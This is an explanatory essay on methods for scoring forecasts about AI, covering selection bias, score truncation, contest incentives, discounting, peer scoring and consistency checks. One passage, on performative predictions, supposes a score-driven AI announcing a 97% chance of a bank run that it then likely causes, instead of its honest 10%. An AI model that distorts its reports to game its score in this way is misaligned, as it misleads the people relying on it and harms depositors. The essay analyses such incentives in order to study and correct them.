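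Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had a scheduled date after that, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large effect from 1.7% of the questions, and such questions could make up a much larger share of a set of long-range AI questions. According to Lehmann, Metaculus corrects for the effect in its public track record.

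The bias can also hide a tendency to give yes too high a probability. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports this tendency among forecasters on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook. If early yeses push up the observed frequency of yes, a chart might make those forecasters look well calibrated.

Selection can be severe for questions about AI dates. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only seven of 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast and five of those before the forecast's 25th percentile. Questions that resolve first will mostly be ones where the event came early, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. The post therefore compared how many of all 41 questions had resolved with how many the community had expected to resolve by then.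 Of the four given a 25% to 50% chance, one had resolved, about what the forecasts implied.

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the questions whose scheduled date has passed, including those that resolved early. Reviewers then have to wait until 2030 to grade anything due in 2030. Lehmann also recommends asking forecasters for a probability for each year, which is a better solution because reviewers could then use the score for unfinished events at any date they had fixed in advance. If a forecaster gave only a total of 40% over four years, a reviewer would have to assume how it was spread. An even 10% a year puts 20% on the first two years, while assuming the same chance in each year that the event hasn't yet happened puts 22.5% on them.

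### Metaculus's score truncation

Metaculus averages each score over the whole period a question was due to be open, even if the question resolves early. If a question due to close in 2030 resolves yes in 2027, the time from the resolution to 2030 counts as a score of zero. Metaculus calls this score truncation.

Without it, users could gain by exaggerating their forecasts early on. The site's example is a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve early only as a yes, so a user could start near 100% and lower the forecast as the deadline approached.

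A two-year question shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the event can happen only on the last day of each year, with a 20% chance in the first year and, if it doesn't happen then, a 20% chance in the second. The honest forecast that it will happen by the end of the second year is 36% during the first year and 20% during the second.

If the site averaged only over the time before resolution, the first year's forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened at the end of that year, and half the score otherwise. The weight on yes would be 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.28, and the weight on no would be 0.64 × ½ = 0.32. The best report for the first year would be 0.28/0.60, or about 47%. With truncation, the first year counts for half the score in every case, so the weights are 0.18 and 0.32 and the best report is 36%, which matches the forecaster's actual probability.

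Without truncation, the incentive is stronger on longer questions, because if the event happened on the first day, that day's forecast would determine the whole score. Metaculus explains that each day is in effect a separate question, whose weight must be set before anyone knows the outcome.

Truncation makes some correct forecasts look unimpressive. If a five-year question resolves yes after six months, a user who said 90% from the start has a Baseline score of +85 for those six months, but only +8.5 averaged over the five years. A user who said 10% gets −23 instead of −232, so truncation shrinks good and bad scores by the same factor.

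### Three dates and the curve between them

Many surveys about AI don't collect a probability for each year. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each task on a list to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

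Levermore (2023) graded the median answers for 32 narrow tasks. Because the definition included an extra year, Levermore compared forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after it. Levermore judged that ten of the tasks had been feasible and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

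The experts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. This supports the experts' general sense of the pace, but not very strongly, because there were only 32 tasks and they were linked.

Levermore didn't fit curves to the answers. If the experts gave 10% by year 3 and 50% by year 10, the grading treated their forecast for year 5.5 as 10%. Levermore thought this rounding was unfair to them. The published medians allow a check:

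- With rounding, the Brier score is 0.213 and the average log loss is 0.93 bits.
- With straight lines between the recorded points, the Brier score is 0.216 and the average log loss is 0.90 bits.

The straight lines raise the probabilities of both the tasks that AI had achieved and those it hadn't, so neither score changes much. A single judgement about what counted as success matters more. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI could concisely explain how it played a game, and Levermore decided that it could. If Levermore had decided otherwise, the rounded scores would have been 0.19 and 0.83 bits.

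The choice of curve matters far more when a reviewer scores the date itself. For several tasks, including generating a video from a photograph, the median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years. Two common smooth curves, the log-normal and the log-logistic, pass exactly through all three points. Straight lines between the points also fit, but the reviewer must then decide where to put the last 10% of the probability. The table spreads it evenly from year 20 to year 100.

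| Log loss in bits | Straight lines | Log-normal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in year 2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Event in year 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| No event by year 40 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The curves give scores within about 0.1 bits of each other if the event happens in the middle of the range, but they differ by nearly 4 bits if it happens very early or very late. That difference is a Bayes factor of about 14, and it comes entirely from the reviewer's choice of curve. Three dates give the reviewer the least information about surprising outcomes, which are the ones people most want to score.

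Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, explains that this also affects events that have not happened yet. If the cut-off falls between two recorded dates, the reviewer knows only that S(c) lies between two values. Yanagisawa also notes that the proof by Rindt and colleagues implicitly assumes a finely divided forecast, and suggests using more than 16 intervals, whereas three recorded dates give only four.

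Reviewers can avoid fitting a curve if they give up measuring in bits. Taggart and colleagues prove that the recorded dates can be scored directly, after replacing any date beyond the cut-off with the cut-off. For the 10% date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event came before it and 0.1 for each year the event came after it. For the 50% date, the penalty is 0.5 a year in either direction, and for the 90% date, the penalties are the reverse of those for the 10% date.

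If a forecaster gives 5, 10 and 20 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates and the cut-off is year 7, an event in year 6 gives penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. If nothing has happened by year 7, the only penalty is 0.2, for the 10% date. Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind works for an average date, so surveys should ask for medians or other percentiles.

Forecasts depend on how the survey words the question, whichever score reviewers use. When the 2016 researchers were asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could create a top-forty song, their median answer was 10 years. When asked for the chance within 10 years, they gave 27.5%. If AI can do it within 10 years, the log loss is 1 bit for the first answer and 1.86 bits for the second. Levermore found that, in a sample of ten tasks, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for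 two and no difference for three.

### Questions that change or disappear

Some questions can never be resolved fairly because their terms change. AI Digest, for example, couldn't resolve its 2025 survey question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion after the company dropped that category.

If the question had asked for a date, the company's removal of the category could have been treated as a cut-off. Suppose a forecaster gave a 36% chance of a higher rating within 12 months, at a constant monthly rate, and the company dropped the category after three months. The forecaster's probability of no increase in those three months was 0.64^(1/4) ≈ 89%, which gives a log loss of 0.16 bits.

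That score would be proper only if the removal were unrelated to how the rating would have changed. A company might drop a category because its models were about to reach a higher rating, or because the risk had turned out to be small, and outsiders may never learn the reason.

Discarding the question doesn't avoid this difficulty. Suppose a rating has a 40% chance of rising, but in half of those cases the company drops the category first. The question then resolves yes 20% of the time and no 60% of the time, and the organisers discard it the other 20%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 20/80 = 25%. That is the chance of a yes given that the question resolves, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the risk reaches the higher level.

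Organisers can instead offer "the company drops or redefines the category" as a third answer. The honest forecast is then 20% yes, 60% no and 20% dropped or redefined, and the log score works as usual. Organisers can't foresee every way a question might break, but they can easily foresee a company rewriting its own risk framework.

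## Incentives under prizes, long waits and questions that never resolve

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some forecasters care more about finishing first, or about being paid while they can still use the money. Others publish forecasts that change what happens. The longest-range questions about AI may never have an outcome to score, so researchers have proposed substitutes.

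### Prizes for finishing first

Suppose twenty people enter a contest with a single yes/no question, and all of them believe the event has a 60% chance. The best log score wins the prize, and ties are broken at random. If everyone is honest, each entrant has a 5% chance of winning. Someone who says 95% while the others say 60% wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The exaggeration lowers that person's expected score by 0.80 bits but makes them twelve times as likely to win the prize.

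If the other nineteen were certain to be honest, saying 61% would work just as well and would lower the expected score by only 0.0003 bits. But they have the same incentive, so they all raise their reports until some entrants do better by betting on a no. In one stable result, twelve people say 100% and eight say 0%. Everyone then has a 5% chance again (0.6/12 or 0.4/8), and nobody gains by switching. Each report is useless by itself, but the average of all twenty is still 60%.

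Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed two forecasters who care both about their own score and about beating each other. Such forecasters should typically push their reports towards 0% or 100%, so they will look overconfident even if they are well calibrated. Readers who take the reports literally will be overconfident too, but those who know about the incentive can correct for it and stay calibrated.

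Contest winners have described choosing their forecasts to improve their chance of a high rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled the games and what the other entrants would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who also chose answers to maximise the chance of winning.

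In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knows the true distributions and competes against 30 others on five numerical questions. Under Metaculus's scoring rule at the time, this forecaster had a 13.5% chance of a top-three place when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated contests and has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the first gain is probably real and the second may be luck. Once a contest had about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

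Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Metaculus's AI progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize, attracted few forecasts in its first round, so the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Eight of the top ten had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast.

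A contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to play safe. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty can fail to be the best strategy however many questions there are, although Aldous had written that it is best in the long run. Suppose one contestant knows which answer to each yes-or-no question is 90% likely, all the rivals say 50% on everything, and the best Brier score wins. If the contestant honestly says 90%, they win only when the likelier answer turns out right on more than 70% of the questions, but if they say 70%, the threshold falls to 60%. Over twelve questions, hedging in this way raises their chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%, even though it worsens their expected Brier score by 0.04 per question.

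Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will report almost honestly if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes.

Linked questions make bold bets more attractive, as in the earlier example of ten benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example in which a hidden coin flip affects every question. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but if two rivals bet on opposite sides of the coin, one of them almost always wins when there are many questions.

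### Replacing the winner with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest in which the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner can give everyone a strict reason to be honest. Their repair is a lottery. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, an entrant's chance of the prize on one question is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

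The entrants' chances of winning add up to 1, and each chance is a proper score with a constant added, so an honest forecast maximises an entrant's chance of winning. In the contest with twenty entrants, saying 95% now lowers the chance from 5% to 4.4%. But skill hardly improves the chance of winning. An entrant who knew the answer for certain would have only a 6.2% chance against nineteen people who said 60%.

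When there are many independent questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. The number of questions needed to pick the best of n honest forecasters grows like n log n under this method, compared with log n if the organiser adds up the scores.

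The lottery can't use the ordinary log score, because an unlimited penalty would require a negative chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues show more generally that a smooth contest can't always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score if it treats entrants alike and gives them a strict reason to be honest. An organiser who accepted only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does, could rescale the log score to fit the lottery. But Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used these lotteries. They think a major reason is that organisers don't want to pick winners at random.

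### Payments that come late or never

If a forecaster can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $100 due in 20 years is worth $37.69 today, and $100 due in 2100 is worth about $2.70. Delay shrinks every possible payment by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself reward dishonest forecasts, but it does weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose a site pays $100 per bit and a day of research would turn a 50% forecast into a calibrated 70%. The research is worth $11.87 on average if the site pays at once, and $4.47 if it pays in 20 years. An organiser who can afford it could solve this by investing $100 per bit now at 5% and paying out the $265 it becomes in 20 years.

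The incentive to be honest fails when one answer pays sooner than the other. Let p be the forecaster's belief, and let a and b be what a dollar paid after a yes and after a no is worth to them today. The forecaster maximises

p × a × ln q + (1 − p) × b × ln(1 − q),

and the best report is q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

| Situation | a | b | Best report for someone who believes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
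| Both answers pay on the same date | equal | equal | 10% |
| A yes pays now and a no in 20 years | 1 | 0.377 | 23% |
| The forecaster ignores the distant payment | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A yes means human extinction | 0 | above 0 | 0% |

Sempere and Lawsen found a real case of a forecaster ignoring a score that was years away. One question on CSET-Foretell was whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. One of the site's best forecasters commented that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years to resolve, by which time they wouldn't care about the score.

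A site can create the same distortion by averaging scores only over the time before a question resolves, as Good Judgment Open did in 2021. If a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks instead of 10%. Metaculus's score truncation prevents this.

Delay is a problem for prediction markets too. *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers*, a wiki page on LessWrong, notes that judging forecasters by profit discourages long-term questions. A share that will pay $1 in 20 years is worth at most 38 cents to a trader who discounts at 5% a year, even if the event is certain. If the price is 50 cents, such a trader won't buy, even when the event is much more likely than the price implies. Lending traders the money they have tied up helps, but their scores then depend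 heavily on the terms of the loan.

A forecaster can be paid for a forecast of human extinction only if people survive, because otherwise nobody will be left to pay or collect. The report that earns the most is therefore 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. Bigger prizes or patient investors can't change this.

In a bet on human extinction, the person worried about it could be paid first. Suppose a sceptic pays them $100 today, and they owe $300 in 20 years if humanity survives. At a 5% discount rate, the deal is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 12%. At 4%, the threshold is 27%, so a small difference in discount rates can hide a large difference in belief. The $100 also rewards the worried person for holding the belief, whether or not it is correct.

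### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. If the AI reports a probability q, the chance of a run becomes

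f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast q is honest here if it is still right after people have read it, so that f(q) = q. Only 10%, 60% and 90% pass that test, and none of them minimizes expected log loss.

| Report | Chance of a run after the report | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.435 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.364 |

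An AI that cared only about its log score would announce a 97% chance of a bank run and very probably cause it. It could honestly have said 10% instead, and the bank would probably have survived. The 97% forecast has the better expected score because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

Calculus shows why honesty fails. The slope of the expected log score, in nats, is

(f(q) − q) / (q(1 − q)) + f′(q) × ln(q/(1 − q)).

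For an honest forecast, the first part is zero, but the second is zero only if the forecast is 50% or a small change in it would not affect the event. So the forecaster can usually gain by moving away from the honest forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. Even when there is exactly one honest forecast, another can score better, and when a forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and unpredictably, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes/no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

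Warnings about AI could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an AI accident has a 40% chance without any forecast, and each percentage point of forecast probability prompts precautions that lower the chance by 0.6 points. The honest forecast is 25%, because publishing it lowers the chance to 25%. But a forecaster who wants the best log score will say about 31%, which lowers the chance to 21%. Here the exaggeration makes people safer. Sempere and Lawsen make the same point about Ebola, where the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one.

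One remedy is to use forecasters who can't gain from influencing the outcomes they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, and learning methods that repeatedly adjust a forecast to the outcomes it produces, end up at or near honest forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If there are two predictors and each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, making the world more predictable raises both scores equally and leaves the rewards unchanged.

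### Scoring people against each other's forecasts

When an outcome will come too late or not at all, organisers can score forecasts against other forecasts. In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which asks two skilled groups the same question and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If the groups can't coordinate, the best guess at that median is often whatever the evidence supports. In a test on questions that did resolve, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the outcomes. Karger and colleagues also used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly.

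The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for sharing the other group's mistakes. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, does best by saying 1%. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025. If the organisers had scored them against a second group of superforecasters with the same outlook, that forecast would have looked excellent.

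Srinivasan and colleagues also compare forecasters with their peers, but use real outcomes to choose the peers. Their method scores a person on one question by averaging the forecasts of the people with the best Brier scores on the other questions, then measuring how far the person's forecast was from that average. Someone who gave 6% to an event that happened, when the best peers averaged 4%, gets a good score despite the bad luck.

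They tested this on a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on a US government programme with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, the new score predicted people's Brier scores on held-out questions better than their ordinary Brier scores did. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best. The incentives are harder to analyse, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't prove that honesty is optimal. A forecaster who knows something that the best peers have missed will lose points for it. This matters for AI because the best forecasters have often been wrong together.

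Self-resolving markets, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, need no outcomes. Traders report one after another, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market may close at random after any report. When it closes, the last trader's forecast replaces the outcome, on the theory that this trader has seen the most information. The market pays everyone except the last few traders according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one, measured by cross-entropy.

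Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 20% to 30% and the market closes at 40%. The trader earns

0.4 × log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(0.7/0.8) = 0.118 bits.

This is what the trader would have earned on average from the real outcome if the true chance were 40%. The evidence for these markets is mainly a proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But there can also be bad equilibria. If all the traders expect the last one to say 20% whatever the evidence, each does best by saying 20% too.

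### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The LEAP survey used a similar idea in the question whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported as probabilities. Panelists read several scenarios for AI in 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match to reality. In the "rapid" scenario, for example, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

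In November 2025, readers raised two objections to treating these figures as the chances of the scenarios. The first was that the best match among a few scenarios may still be a poor match, so choosing the rapid scenario doesn't mean that everything in it has happened. The second was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

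The two readings agree only when everyone on the panel is certain to choose the same scenario in 2030. The rapid scenario's share would then be either 0 or 100%, and its average share would equal its probability. The more the panel is likely to disagree about what has happened, the less readers can infer from the answers about the scenario's probability.

The distinction also affects the scoring. If 60% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario in 2030, an answer of 23% will be 37 percentage points too low. It would be wrong to give it a surprisal of 2.1 bits, because the 23% was a forecast of the panel's share, not the probability of the scenario.

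### Checking forecasts for consistency

A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AI will do some task by 2030 and a 30% chance that it will do so by 2035 has made a mistake, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. We can tell this without knowing the outcome. Changing both forecasts to 35% lowers the total log loss whatever happens.

| When AI does the task | Log loss for 40% and 30% | Log loss for 35% and 35% |
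|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 3.06 bits | 3.03 bits |
| 2031 to 2035 | 2.47 bits | 2.14 bits |
| Later or never | 1.25 bits | 1.24 bits |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and a different group of colleagues turned this into an automatic test. Their program generates logically related questions, asks an AI system for probabilities, and calculates the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the system's contradictions. In the example above, the trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on 2030 for 40 cents, buy a $1 bet on 2035 for 30 cents, and keep at least 10 cents. Systems with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

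But consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance by 2050 and 0.12% by 2100 is consistent, and so is someone who gives it 15% and 20%. If developers trained AI forecasters to pass these tests, the link between consistency and accuracy could also weaken, because a system can remove its contradictions without learning anything about the world.

### Near-term questions about long-run risks

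Another substitute is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

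At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Much of that small change had causes outside these activities, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

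Waiting for the outcome would probably do little to settle which group forecast better. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics will lead by only log₂(0.9988/0.80) = 0.32 bits, a Bayes factor of 1.25. A catastrophe would put the concerned group ahead by 7.4 bits, but there might be nobody left to compare the scores.

So participants looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would move their estimates as much as possible. The log score can measure a crux by how much learning its answer should lower a person's expected log loss on the long-run question. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance, and the crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The participant's expected log loss, which is the entropy of the forecast, is 0.811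 bits now and will average 0.769 bits once the crux resolves. The crux is worth the difference of 0.042 bits, or 5% of what the participant would gain by learning whether the catastrophe happens.

In the institute's example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on how a crux question resolves. Learning how it resolves is worth 0.0075 bits on average, or 9% of the information the sceptic would get from the answer to the main question. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the answer to the main question.

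One of the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, even though forecasting tournaments often ask about them.

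The groups disagreed mostly about things that won't be known by 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

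A crux also depends on people correctly predicting how they will react to its answer. In 2030, a participant might explain away an answer they had expected to find persuasive. Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how they would react to several linked answers together. Getting the cruxes right also wouldn't show that someone's estimate for 2100 is sound, since the XPT found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

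### AI forecasters on long-range questions

AI forecasters now rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they could make some of these methods much cheaper. Answering thousands of related questions would exhaust a human panel, but an AI system can do it for the cost of the computing.

Cruxes require conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe if METR finds dangerous abilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author talked to the institute's researchers in 2026. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

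AI systems, like people, have forecast AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, so the Navier–Stokes solution had a surprisal of 4.32 bits. Some researchers thought the repeated underestimates since 2022 were one large linked error that may not continue. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly for AI. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because the system raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow from that assumption.

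Nobody yet knows how good AI systems are at forecasting decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were people. The ideal experiment would remove everything an AI system knows about recent decades and ask it to predict what happened in them.

That is hard to do, because knowledge of the future leaks into tests on past events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to pages from before 2020 and got an article on how the Electoral College works. The search engine had apparently learned the connection from the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. If testers in 2025 already know the answer, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Training a system only on old text would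 avoid most of these leaks, but the system would have much less to learn from and would probably forecast worse than the systems people want to test.
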